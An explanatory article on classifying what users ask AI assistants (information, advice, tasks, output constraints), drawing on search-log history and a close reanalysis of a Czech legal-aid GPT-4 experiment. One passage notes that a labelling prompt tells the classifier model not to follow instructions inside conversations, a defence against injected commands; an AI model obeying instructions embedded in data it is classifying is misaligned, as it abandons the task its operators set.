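# Classifying what users ask an AI assistant and what constraints they set: auditing real usage for unmet needs and misuse

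## What it means to sort an assistant's logs by what users ask

An organisation that runs an AI assistant usually keeps a log of what people typed and what the assistant replied. Auditors can sort that log by the kind of help each user asked for and then count the requests of each kind. The sorting takes judgement, for example with this invented message: "My mother takes warfarin and has come down with a cold. Which cold remedies are safe with it? Make it a short list I can text to my sister."

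Labellers could reasonably classify this request in three ways. One might call it information-seeking, because whether a remedy interacts with a blood thinner is a question of fact. Another might call it advice-seeking, a request for help in deciding what to do in the user's own situation, because someone is about to buy medicine for a particular woman. A third might call it a task request, one that asks the assistant to produce or change something, because the user wants a list ready to send. The message also contains stated facts, which are details of the user's situation (the mother, the warfarin and the cold), and output constraints, which are requirements on the answer itself (it must be a list, short and suitable for a text message). A labeller interested only in subject matter would ignore these distinctions and label the message "health".

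### What a log contains

Search engines kept logs long before assistants did. In *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log* (1999), Silverstein, Marais and colleagues studied a log of about a billion requests made to the AltaVista search engine over six weeks. They counted almost 285 million sessions, treating each as an attempt to fill a single information need.

An assistant's log also contains the replies and has more structure. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They define a conversation as one session, shown on a single page of the ChatGPT interface. Each conversation consists of messages, each with a sender (the user, the assistant or a software tool), text and some metadata. A turn usually means one user message and the reply to it, though some researchers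 count only the user's message. Most conversations are short. For *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) read 899 public conversations and found a median of two user turns and a mean of 4.67, so a few long conversations raise the average.

Auditors have to decide whether to label messages, conversations or users, a choice they call the unit of analysis. A message can be impossible to understand on its own. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, gives the example "give me 10 more". For this reason, its classifier also received three other prompts from the same conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that across 8,133 conversations of several turns, the last prompt contained only about a third of the content words the user had typed. In nearly half of the conversations, at least one explicit part of the request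 appeared only in earlier messages.

### Labels, codebooks and the model that applies them

An intent taxonomy is a fixed set of labels for what a user is asking the assistant to do. It can be as small as three questions about each request, as in one scheme tried on a legal-aid service. The accompanying codebook is longer and contains a definition for each label, examples, and rules for requests that fit more than one label. For the warfarin message, one such rule might be that if the user wants facts in list form, the request is labelled information-seeking and the list is recorded as an output constraint. Someone else could write the opposite rule, but every labeller has to follow the same one for the counts to be consistent.

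Codebooks usually need revision. Three researchers took four rounds to write the one in *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers worked with a coding assistant. The final version has seven main categories and 20 subcategories, and a message can have several labels because developers often did several things in one message.

People used to apply codebooks by hand, but a language model now does most of the reading. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations this way. GitHub user cipherself (2025) copied the study's instructions to the model, GPT-5-mini, in *openai-classifier-prompts*. One prompt sorts messages into three groups. "Asking" covers requests for information or advice that will inform the user or help with a decision, and its definition is followed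 by five sample messages. "Doing" covers requests for output that the model mostly creates itself, such as an email or code. "Expressing" covers everything else. A program gives the model these definitions and the conversation, then stores the one label the model returns for the last user message. The prompt that separates work from non-work also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the conversation. Without that line, a model asked to label "rewrite this HR complaint" might rewrite the complaint instead.

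In zero-shot classification, the model receives definitions but no labelled examples. The ChatGPT prompts include examples, so they are not quite zero-shot.

Much of the outcome depends on how the labels are defined, however good the model is. Under the definition just quoted, the warfarin question counts as Asking whether it is read as a request for facts or for advice. An auditor who wants to distinguish the two needs different labels.

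### Where the idea comes from: Broder's three kinds of search

Andrei Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) divided queries into three classes by what the user wants to do. Broder thought that a large part of web searching had an aim other than finding information, contrary to the usual assumption in information retrieval. Navigational queries aim at a site the user already has in mind, as with "Greyhound Bus". Informational queries look for something to read, as with "Scoville heat units". Transactional queries aim at a site where the user will do something, such as shop or download a file.

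Broder estimated the shares of navational, transactional and informational searches in two ways. Between June and November 2001, randomly chosen AltaVista users were shown a pop-up survey about what they were trying to do, and 3,190 gave valid answers. One question was enough to identify the navigational searches, but Broder could find no simple question that separated transactional from informational ones, so he estimated that split by reading 200 queries alongside the users' explanations of them. For the second estimate, he drew 1,000 queries at random from a day's log, removed the non-English and sexual ones, and inspected the first 400 that remained.

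| Type of query | User survey | Log, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% (estimate) | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% (estimate) | 30% |

The two columns agree fairly well, but in both, a query was classed as "informational" when it looked neither navigational nor transactional, so mistakes in identifying those two types also affected the informational count. Broder acknowledged that the log figures were uncertain, writing that inferring intent from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

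Later work supports him. In *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (2008), Jansen, Booth and Spink wrote software that applied the same three labels to a log of more than 1.5 million queries and classified over 80% of them as informational. The logs and classification rules both differed, so the gap between 48% and 80% is poor evidence that people had changed how they search.

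In Broder's paper, queries with sexual content made up under 1% of the survey responses but about 12% of the log. People who volunteer to describe their searches are an unusual group, and they leave things out. This matters for audits because a log, though it has its own gaps, includes what users would rather not tell a surveyor.

### Why a typed sentence carries more than a query

Broder had very little text to work with. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an analysis of roughly 15 million queries to the MSN search engine, in which the average query was 2.4 words long and 90.3% had fewer than five words. Someone with the warfarin problem would have typed "warfarin cold remedies". The query would not have mentioned the mother, the sister or the text message, so a labeller could not have known whether it came from a worried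 daughter or a pharmacy student.

Messages to assistants are longer than search queries, though how much longer depends on the log. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms. The assistants in that study shortened the prompts into web search queries, mostly of fewer than 10 to 15 terms, which is some of the trimming that searchers used to do themselves. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports much shorter prompts, with a median of 13 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is a single sentence, but still several times the length of the average MSN query.

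The extra words in chatbot prompts are often about the user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that people learned to leave context out of searches and are learning to give it to chatbots because the answers get better. One author read 100 conversations from each country that the classifier had marked as Expressing. Hardly any consisted of feelings alone. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying, and asked what to do. These examples can't show how common the pattern is, because only one person read the conversations and they came from users who had agreed to share their histories for pay.

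A separate check of the classifier supports the same conclusion, though. A human labeller agreed with only 35% of the model's Expressing labels. The paper attributes the disagreement to conversations in which people both disclosed something and asked for something. The model could assign only one label, and it often labelled these conversations Expressing. This is a practical reason to record stated facts separately from the type of request.

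### What auditors hope to find

The purpose of such an audit is to find unmet needs and misuse. Unmet needs are things that users come to the assistant for and do not get from it or from other services. Misuse is the use of the assistant to harm others or to break the provider's rules.

Counts can help identify where to look for unmet needs. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health and wellness was the largest cluster of conversations in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). They suggest that people turn to ChatGPT first to explain symptoms where a doctor's advice is costly or uncertain. That is a reasonable guess, but their data don't include outcomes, so we can't tell whether the answers were accurate or helpful, and a large cluster of health questions could equally come from people whose needs were met.

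In an audit for misuse, the labels mostly reduce the number of conversations people have to read. A small team cannot read a million conversations, but it can read every request for a message that poses as a bank, though the request alone will not show whether its author is planning fraud or staff training.

### Request, goal and topic

That last difficulty comes from confusing the request (what the user literally asks the assistant to do), the goal (what the user wants it for) and the topic (the subject it concerns). In the warfarin message, the request is for a list of safe remedies and the topic is medicines. The goal is presumably to look after the mother, but the user may be trying to win an argument with the sister.

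Research papers use "intent" to mean at least two things, the user's request and the user's goal. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) defines it as a task independent of topic, which is close to the request. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) defines it as the user's purpose in conversing, which sounds like the goal, but its categories include summarization and information lookup, which are requests. Two published tables of "user intent" may therefore count different things.

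Labellers who guess at goals also disagree more. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) gave two people the same five categories and ten segments of Bing Chat conversations, and the two agreed on three of the segments. A typical disagreement was over the question "Does the state of Washington have income tax?" One annotator tended to label such factual questions "learning", assuming the user was studying something, though nothing in the log supported that. After the researchers told annotators to rely on the evidence and added examples of what each category excludes, disagreement fell to 20%.

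On a further 124 conversations, 13 of the two annotators' 20 disagreements were still between information retrieval and learning, and GPT-4 chose information retrieval for 12 conversations that the human majority had labelled learning. Shah and colleagues preferred GPT-4's labels as more literal and consistent. That seems right for labelling requests, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was right about the users. No one had asked them, and some may well have been studying.

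Asking them is possible. Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025), in *Rethinking Search Intent*, had 82 people go back through their own recent search and chatbot sessions and state both the immediate aim and the longer-term one. An auditor with nothing but a log has no such recourse, and Shelby and colleagues draw the sensible conclusion: they label only the action they can observe, since very different motives can lie behind the same action. (Their complaint that search taxonomies miss the work users do to steer a conversation is a separate matter.)

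Topic is easier to identify from the text, and it needs its own label. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses separate sets of labels for what the user wants done, the subject, and how a follow-up relates to the previous task. A request type or a topic alone is too vague to act on. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" puts a question about symptoms together with one about religious practice. Similarly, the topic "health" includes both a patient asking whether to see a doctor and a student asking for an essay on cholera.

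### The order of work

An audit goes through five steps.

1. Define the labels, and write the codebook before counting anything.
2. Draw a sample of messages or conversations from the log.
3. Label the sample, nowadays with a language model. Researchers call the results silver labels.
4. Check them against a gold set, a smaller sample whose labels people have checked.
5. Interpret the counts, with the errors from the check in hand.

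In practice, people return to the definitions and revise them after running the checks. As a rule of thumb, Shah and colleagues suggest that if more than about 5% of the data lands under "Other", the taxonomy probably lacks a category. They also advise considering whether to drop a category with too few cases, but warn that its cases will then fall under other labels and some of the earlier checks may need repeating.

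## A three-question scheme tried on a legal-aid service

The legal-aid scheme comes from an experiment by Frank Bold, a Czech group that runs a commercial law firm and a non-profit online legal counselling centre. In spring 2023 the group let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions through a web form. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, sorted the queries by whether users stated facts, whether they wanted information or advice, and whether they set requirements for the answer. They did not study whether GPT-4's answers were right.

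Michal Kuk ran the experiment at Frank Bold. Jakub Harasta, of Masaryk University's law faculty, joined for the analysis under a rule that kept users' personal data from him.

### How the service worked

The service ran from 3 May to 25 July 2023. Users had to register with a full name and a valid email address. They typed a question into a single box and waited up to three minutes for the complete answer. From 25 May, they could ask to receive it by email instead. The service treated each question separately, so users who wanted to reply to an answer or add a forgotten detail had to submit a new question. They could submit at most ten questions a day.

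A program searched Frank Bold's guides, articles and blog posts (later also some statutes) for passages similar to the question submitted through the form, and sent them to GPT-4 with the question. GPT-4 also received a system message, a standing set of instructions from Frank Bold describing how to structure the answer. Frank Bold changed the system message, the search method and the version of GPT-4 along the way, because the project was meant for experimenting.

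Before asking anything, users learned which areas of law the tool handled best and that it could not draft documents or look things up online. The answer came with a reminder not to trust it without checking it, ideally with a lawyer.

In all, 1,262 people submitted 4,045 queries. Kuk and Harasta removed duplicates and off-topic questions, such as how long the flight from New York to Prague takes, which left 3,847 queries from 1,252 users. Of these users, 55% asked only one question. Another 5% asked more than ten each, so about 60 people must have submitted at least about a sixth of the remaining queries.

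The median query was 117 characters long, a sentence or two. A few users typed a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce", and a few pasted in whole documents or email histories. The longest query was 8,499 characters.

### Where the three codes came from

Kuk and Harasta drew 200 queries at random and wrote labels, which they call codes, to describe them. They started from a framework by Cheong, Xia and colleagues in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024) and revised the codes as they went.

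That framework came from seven online workshops, not from a log. Cheong and colleagues held them in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, most of them in the United States and 12 of them attorneys. The experts looked at realistic questions from the public, many adapted from a Reddit forum, and discussed how a chatbot should respond, with options ranging from refusing to recommending a course of action. The researchers condensed the discussions into 25 considerations. Nine concern the query itself, under three headings: the relevant facts, the relevant laws, and the nature of the answer the user wants. Under the last heading, the experts distinguished between users who want plain information, as a search engine would give, and users who want an opinion or a strategy, such as an estimate of whether they would win.

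Kuk and Harasta ended up with these three codes:

- **Facts.** The query describes the user's own situation, or includes a document about it. Otherwise it contains no facts.
- **Information or advice.** The query asks for legal information, such as a particular statute or court decision. Otherwise it asks what the user should do.
- **Control.** The query sets requirements for the answer's structure or format, which makes them output constraints. Otherwise it is open-ended, and in the authors' words the user "grants control" to the model.

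The facts code records only whether a query contains any facts, but the experts wanted to know whether it contained enough for safe advice. Often it did not. "So many facts are missing," said one. Under this code, a query with one stray detail gets the same label as a complete case history. The control code is even further from what the experts described in the workshops, where the "desired answer" meant information, opinion or emotional support, and rarely a format.

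Four invented queries show the codes at work.

| Invented query | Facts | Seeks | Output constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord wants me out by Friday because he is selling the flat. My lease runs until March. What should I do?" | Yes | Advice | No |
| "Which section of the Civil Code deals with easements? Just the number, please." | No | Information | Yes |
| "inheritance" | No | Information | No |
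| "My neighbour has built a shed half a metre from my fence. List the steps for complaining to the building office." | Yes | Advice? | Yes |

Kuk and Harasta interpret two of the possible combinations as signs of how users see GPT-4. A user who states facts, seeks advice and leaves the answer open, like the tenant in the first row, treats it as a human expert. A user who states no facts, seeks information and constrains the answer, like the one asking about easements, treats it as a sophisticated search engine. The "Inheritance" and shed queries match neither combination.

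The shed query is also hard to label. The steps for filing a complaint may be the same for everyone and so count as information, but the user plainly wants help with a dispute. The published category descriptions are two or three sentences long and contain no rule for such cases.

### The counts

GPT-4o, a later model than the one that had answered the questions, labelled all 3,847 queries zero-shot from those descriptions.

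| Label | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States facts | 1,153 | 29.95% |
| Seeks advice | 1,349 | 35.07% |
| Sets an output constraint | 1,099 | 28.57% |

(The first percentage should be 29.97%, but the error is negligible.) Only 129 queries (3.35%) had the human-expert profile, and 117 (3.04%) had the search-engine profile. Kuk and Harasta describe both ends of their spectrum as "almost unpopulated".

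A share of 3% sounds tiny, but three yes-or-no codes produce eight combinations, so even if every code split the log evenly and the codes were unrelated, each combination would hold only one query in eight. A better yardstick uses the actual shares. If the codes were independent, meaning that one label on a query gave no clue to the others, the expected size of a combination would be the product of its shares times the number of queries:

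- Human expert: 0.2997 × 0.3507 × 0.7143 × 3,847 ≈ 289
- Search engine: 0.7003 × 0.6493 × 0.2857 × 3,847 ≈ 500

So the human-expert profile has less than half the queries that independence predicts, and the search-engine profile has less than a quarter. With this many queries, chance can't explain gaps of that size.

The published totals can also be used to work out how many queries meet exactly one or two of the three criteria. If each query gets a point for stating facts, a point for seeking advice and a point for being open-ended, the log has 1,153 + 1,349 + 2,748 = 5,250 points. The 129 human-expert queries have three points each, 387 in all, and the 117 search-engine queries have none. That leaves 4,863 points for the other 3,601 queries, each of which has one or two. One point per query accounts for 3,601 of these, so the remaining 1,262 must be second points. Therefore 1,262 queries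 have two points and 2,339 have one.

| Points (facts, advice, open-ended) | Queries in the log | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 500 |
| One | 2,339 | 1,733 |
| Two | 1,262 | 1,325 |
| All three | 129 | 289 |

### Why a single scale fits badly

If users differed along one scale, from those who treat GPT-4 as a search engine to those who treat it as a lawyer, people near the lawyer end would be more likely to state facts, ask for advice and leave the answer open. The three codes would therefore tend to occur together, and both ends of the table would contain more cases than if the codes were independent.

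In the Frank Bold log, far fewer queries fall at either end, and they cluster at one point. The variance of the points is 0.36, whereas unrelated codes would give 0.64 and a single scale would give even more. The average correlation between two codes is about −0.2, so a query with one supposed mark of the human-expert attitude was, if anything, less likely to have another.

Part of the problem is that the search-engine profile requires an output constraint. People rarely set one when they use a search engine, since a query of two or three words leaves no room to specify a format. The one-word queries in Frank Bold's log, "rent" and "divorce", are as close to web searches as anything in it, but they fall outside the profile because they contain no constraint.

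Such bare queries (no facts, information-seeking, open-ended) are the largest of the eight combinations. Of the 1,099 queries with a constraint, 117 have the search-engine profile, so at most 982 of the 2,339 one-point queries have a constraint. The remaining one-point queries, at least 1,357, got their point for being open-ended and are therefore bare. They make up at least 35% of the log, and no other combination can be that large.

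Constraints might fit better at the same end of the scale as facts and advice. The scale would then run from people who type a bare topic to people who explain their situation and specify what they want back. The published totals aren't enough to tell whether this works better, because that depends on how many queries had all three. If the three occurred independently, about 116 queries would have all of them.

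### What mislabelling could have done

These findings depend on GPT-4o having labelled the queries correctly, which nobody checked. Kuk and Harasta acknowledge this and warn that the precise numbers might differ significantly with another method, such as labelling by hand.

Random labelling errors alone could not have produced the pattern. If GPT-4o's errors on each label had been unrelated to the query's other labels, they would have weakened any real pattern and moved the two profiles towards 289 and 500, not past them. To produce the pattern, the errors on one label would have to depend on the query's other labels.

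GPT-4o may have caused this by mistaking facts for constraints. A user who writes "I rent a flat in Brno and have no written lease" has narrowed the range of useful answers, so a model working from a two-sentence definition might not label the query open-ended. Queries with facts would then lose the open-ended label, and fewer queries would fit the human-expert profile. The constraint label would go mostly to queries with facts, so fewer queries would fit the search-engine profile too. If that is what happened, the users' real behaviour might still fit a single scale.

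The error would have to be large, though. If the other two pairs of codes were unrelated, these totals would be possible only if about 280 of the 1,153 queries with facts kept the open-ended label. That is 24% of them, compared with 71% of the whole log. Someone with access to the log could probably settle this by reading fifty queries that GPT-4o labelled as having both facts and a constraint.

### Do users overshare?

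The first of several warnings Kuk and Harasta draw from the log is that people tell a chatbot too much. Their main evidence is Kuk's experience of removing personal information from the queries before he shared them. He found the amount of detail "staggering". They give no count of queries that named a person or disclosed something such as an illness or a debt. They report that about 30% of queries contained facts of some kind, and they accept that only a minority overshared.

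This is still credible as a warning about privacy. Kuk had read the queries, and Frank Bold held them alongside users' full names. Experts in Cheong and colleagues' workshops added that chatbot conversations normally lack the legal protection of conversations with an attorney, so an opponent in court may be able to obtain them.

But Kuk and Harasta also suggest that a human lawyer would probably not have needed so much detail, and they didn't ask any lawyers to judge that. Other research has found that laypeople leave out important details. In a pilot study for *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates two minutes to read about a real civil case, then had them write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute. The eight students without legal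 training included 68.1%, in messages almost as long. The study was small, and remembering a stranger's case differs from describing one's own, but the comparison with law students suggests that laypeople leave out some details because they don't know which ones matter.

Attorneys have made similar observations. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked four attorneys to review chatbot conversations based on real court cases. One of the personal injury lawyers objected that the chatbots never asked people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. In that lawyer's experience, clients "just focus on broken bones".

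The same person can do both. For example, a tenant can paste in 8,000 characters of angry emails and forget to mention the date on the eviction notice. A lawyer meeting the tenant in person would ask for the date. Frank Bold's form didn't allow for follow-up questions, so users had good reason to include everything that might be relevant.

### Were the expectations unfeasible?

GPT-4o classified about 35% of queries as seeking advice. Kuk and Harasta write that in many of these, users asked which procedure to choose, what it would cost or how likely they were to win. Answering such questions, they write, would take first-hand knowledge of how particular courts work. They conclude that users often had "unfeasible expectations".

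The study did not count these kinds of question separately, and they differ a good deal. A question about costs may need only a published list of court fees. Whether an expectation is feasible also depends on what the tool can do, which the study deliberately left out.

The expectation has since proved realistic in that chatbots do give legal advice, though the advice can be poor. Escher and colleagues put requests for legal advice to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, and 58.4% of the responses went beyond legal information into what US courts count as legal advice. They wrote the requests to elicit advice, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots give it in ordinary use. Each of the four attorneys reviewed ten conversations, and they found advice that was incomplete, misleading and in places dangerous. They judged it by the standard of competent counsel, which many people who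 turn to a chatbot can't afford.

Predicting the outcome of a case looks harder, because users may leave out essential details and models may not flag the omission. When Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models consultations with essential details missing, the models flagged the omission in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34% to 41%, they went straight to predicting the verdict.

Predictions can also be unstable when the model has all the facts. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four models up to 20 times how a Czech court would divide the care of children after a divorce. In the version where a mother called Eve had repeatedly hurt the father, the ratios GPT-5 nano gave in response to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and stronger ones may do better. Still, "unfeasible" was a fair description of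 this sort of question in 2023.

The warning is harder to reconcile with the paper's totals. Nearly 65% of queries sought information, and only 3.35% treated GPT-4 as a human expert, as the paper defines it. But the paper also states that advice was often both the need behind a query and a direct expectation, and that users tend to approach the model as if it could replace a human expert.

### Is an open question dangerous?

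Kuk and Harasta are most worried about the 71% of queries that GPT-4o labelled open-ended. They argue that when users give the model control, it becomes more prone to invent things or wander off the subject, and that users who skim the answer may come away with a false sense of competence. They did not test either claim, because they did not compare answers to open and constrained queries or measure what users understood.

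When users of this service left the format open, Frank Bold's system message already prescribed a structure, so the choice was not really left to the model. The paper suggests this may be why query length had almost no correlation with answer length (r = 0.059).

Some later evidence supports them. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models summarised 100 news articles and other models judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. The rate of unfaithful summaries fell from 7.20% without a length limit to 5.04% with a limit of 50 words. The test without a limit included a sixth model that was left out of the test with the limit, which may explain some of the drop. A shorter summary also contains fewer statements that could be wrong.

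Asking for brevity can make answers less accurate when the model has no article to stick to. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions that included false premises taken from satirical websites and similar sources. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 were significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, perhaps because explaining why a question is mistaken takes a few sentences.

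Demands about content can do more harm. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of several computer science topics, choosing fields where most of the important papers appear at conferences. With step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, 66% to 75% of the models' suggestions were real papers but not journal articles. With more reasoning, that share fell to between 13% and 26%, but the models more often gave a real conference paper false journal details or invented a paper.

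The legal equivalent would be "Give me three Supreme Court rulings that support my case" from someone whose case has no such support. GPT-4o would presumably have labelled that query as keeping control over the answer, yet the query is more dangerous than an open question about the user's legal position. The risk depends on what the constraint is, but a word limit and a demand for favourable precedents get the same control code. On this evidence, we have no good reason to think that 71% of Frank Bold's users left themselves exposed.

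### How the form shaped the requests

Before asking anything, users had read an announcement, filled in a registration form and seen a page of instructions. Any of these could have changed what they asked, and the size of each effect is unknown because there was no second version of the service to compare. The queries may therefore not show how people turn to a language model when left to themselves, although Kuk and Harasta describe them as intuitive in that sense.

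The publicity encouraged requests for advice. A launch notice on a Czech legal news site, epravo.cz's *Právní poradenství poháněné umělou inteligencí. Frank Bold spustil veřejné testování* (2023), called the tool AI-powered legal counselling in its headline and offered 3,000 questions free. A third of the queries then asked for legal advice, and it would be unreasonable to blame users for that. The notice also listed the tool's strong subjects, including planning and building law, energy, the environment, and how town halls work. These may have attracted officials and campaigners with general questions about the rules, and so raised the share of information-seeking queries. The study had no background data on users to check this.

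The lack of follow-up questions probably lowered the other two figures. People who talk to a lawyer, or to a chatbot that asks questions, supply many of their facts in reply. The 30% includes only users who volunteered some facts at the start. People also tend to add constraints late, when they have seen a first answer and want it shorter or in plainer language. On Frank Bold's form, those users had to use another of their ten questions and wait again, or accept the answer they had.

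The instruction that the tool could not draft documents had the most obvious effect, since it told people not to make a whole class of request. People do ask for drafts where nothing forbids it. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examined a set of conversations from a general-purpose chatbot and found that, of those with legal content, 10.0% were mainly requests to draft a document and 52.1% mainly sought advice on the user's rights and options. The set deliberately over-represented legal conversations, so these figures are not estimates for the chatbot's users as a whole. Some of Frank Bold's users may have ignored the instruction and asked for a letter to their landlord. The scheme had no label for drafting, so GPT-4o would have had to classify such a request as either information or advice.

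## Separating requests for information, advice and finished work

Frank Bold's scheme had labels for information and advice, but a codebook for a wider log also needs a task label. It must then define where explaining becomes advising, and where answering a question becomes producing a document. These definitions can change the counts substantially. Published figures for the share of requests that seek advice, or something close to it, range from under 1% to over 70%.

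### Information or advice

Mohseni and Spanakis use the label "information or explanation" for questions about how a legal concept or system works. "How does eviction work?" falls under this label, and its answer is the same for every tenant in the country. Their example of "rights-and-options advice" is "Can my landlord evict me for this?" Neither user asks what to do, but answering the second question requires applying the law to what the tenant did.

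Kuk and Harasta's definition of advice, asking what the user should do, leaves the second question in doubt, because read literally it asks only whether something is lawful. Most auditors will want to count it as advice all the same, since the tenant will probably decide whether to stay, leave or find a lawyer on the strength of the answer. Two definitions that deal with the pair are:

- **Information-seeking.** The user wants facts or an explanation, and a correct answer would be the same whoever asked.
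- **Advice-seeking.** The user wants help in deciding what to do, or wants to know how a rule or a finding applies to their own situation.

The phrase "whoever asked" needs a limit. Whether Monday is a public holiday depends on where the user lives, but anyone would call that a request for information. The codebook should state that a question does not become a request for advice just because its answer depends on the user's location or the date.

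The labelling scheme also needs a rule against guessing. Someone who asks "Can a landlord evict a tenant for keeping a dog?" probably has a dog but hasn't said so, and a labeller who assumes they do is classifying a suspected goal instead of the request. Under a no-guessing rule, the question counts as a request for information. The advice count will then miss people who describe a personal problem in general terms. That is a real loss, but it is consistent, whereas guesses would vary between labellers.

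Keywords can't replace these rules. For *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, Kilian and Elsweiler (2026) interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport and identified 720 requests in the clerks' accounts of their work. Some visitors who began with "Where is" wanted a location and others wanted directions, and the researchers could tell these apart only by knowing what the visitor was trying to do. One traveller asked whether the main station was safe and whether she could go there alone. The first question is about the station and the second is about her plans, but a clerk would probably answer both in one sentence.

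Requests for instructions are the hardest to classify. "How do I file an appeal?" contains the word "I", but the steps may be the same for everyone, as with the invented query about complaining to the building office over a neighbour's shed. Mohseni and Spanakis use a separate label, "procedural how-to", for requests about concrete steps, forms and deadlines. This is better than merging them into another category at the start, because an auditor can later count them as either information or advice and see how much the result changes.

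*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) treats advice as a kind of information-seeking, arguing that separating it from learning would fragment the category needlessly. It divides information-seeking queries by the sort of answer they need. "Factoid" queries need a single verifiable fact or a concise description, while "analytical" queries need reasoning or judgement and include requests for instructions, comparisons, predictions and personal advice.

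This division does not correspond to the one between information and advice. "Why did the Roman Republic fall?" would be analytical, although nobody has to make a decision based on the answer. One of the published examples of a factoid query is "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?", and someone may take the drug because of the answer. Another example, which asks how to calculate VAT on a shopping list in the Philippines, is marked factoid. That seems to break the paper's own guidelines, which class all procedures as analytical.

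Separating analytical from factoid queries identifies questions that models handle worse. Ceron and colleagues put their queries to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and scored the answers on six measures of fairness and safety. The average failure rate was 10.4% for analytical queries and 6.4% for factoid ones. More than half of that gap came from one measure, whether answers that gave guidance included suitable disclaimers and referrals to professionals (failure rates of 21.3% and 7.3%). Factoid queries presumably call for guidance less often, so there may have been fewer chances to fail. Auditors looking for dangerous answers would benefit from recording advice-seeking separately, because otherwise the allergy question would be grouped with questions about the capitals of Europe.

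### An answer or a finished product

Every reply from an assistant is something the model has produced, so "the user wants something produced" can't define a task request. OpenAI's "Doing" label is for output "created primarily by the model", but its first example is a request to rewrite an email in a more formal style, and most of the content of a rewritten email comes from the user. The definition and example are from a prompt that OpenAI reprints in the documentation for Signals, its public dataset on how people use ChatGPT.

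United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 study, reports that two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied. A labeller who read "created primarily by the model" literally could exclude many of these requests.

A workable rule is to count a request as a task if the user names something for the assistant to make or change, such as a letter, a program, an essay or an image. "Explain how eviction works" is then information-seeking, and "Write a paragraph on how eviction works" is a task. Ceron and colleagues make the same distinction. It is somewhat arbitrary, since a model could return the same paragraph to both users, but labellers can apply it without guessing how the user will use the text.

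Requests that specify a format can follow the rule suggested for the warfarin message, which treats a list of facts as information with an output constraint. OpenAI's example of a project timeline laid out as a table is a task with a constraint, because the assistant has to create the timeline. Translation can count as either information or a task. Ceron and colleagues class "How do you say hello in Chinese?" as content creation, although most people would call it a question of fact.

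The table below applies these rules to some invented messages.

| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "How does eviction work?" | Information | The answer is the same whoever asks |
| "Can a landlord evict a tenant for keeping a dog?" | Information | The user mentions no dog of their own |
| "Can my landlord evict me for this?" | Advice | The answer depends on what this user did |
| "How do I appeal an eviction order?" | How-to | The user wants steps, not a view on whether to appeal |
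| "Is it worth appealing?" | Advice | The user is deciding |
| "What does this clause in my lease mean?" | Information | The clause means the same to any reader |
| "Explain eviction in three bullet points." | Information | The bullet points are an output constraint |
| "Write to my landlord disputing the notice." | Task | The user names a thing to make |

Mohseni and Spanakis would label the lease question "document review", a category for the analysis of existing documents. It turned out to be rare. Among their 1,367 conversations with legal content, the main request was:

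- rights-and-options advice in 52.1%
- information or explanation in 21.4%
- procedural how-to in 13.2%
- drafting a document in 10.0%
- reviewing a document in 1.4%
- something else, such as a quiz on contract law, in 1.9%.

A language model assigned these request types and nobody checked its labels, so small differences between the shares mean little. Requests for advice outnumber requests for explanation by enough that only many errors in one direction would reverse the order.

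People also ask for several things at once, as in "Is this notice legal, and can you write to my landlord for me?" OpenAI's prompt allows one label per message and tells the model to choose Doing if the message includes a request for output, so the legal question would not be counted. Mohseni and Spanakis let a conversation have secondary labels as well as a main one. Including secondary labels raises the share of conversations containing rights-and-options advice from 52.1% to 62.5%, and the share containing explanation from 21.4% to 36.6%. A single-label scheme would have missed about a sixth of the conversations that sought advice and two-fifths of those that sought an explanation. Single labels undercount requests for information the most because people often want something explained as a step towards something else.

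### Asking, Doing and Expressing

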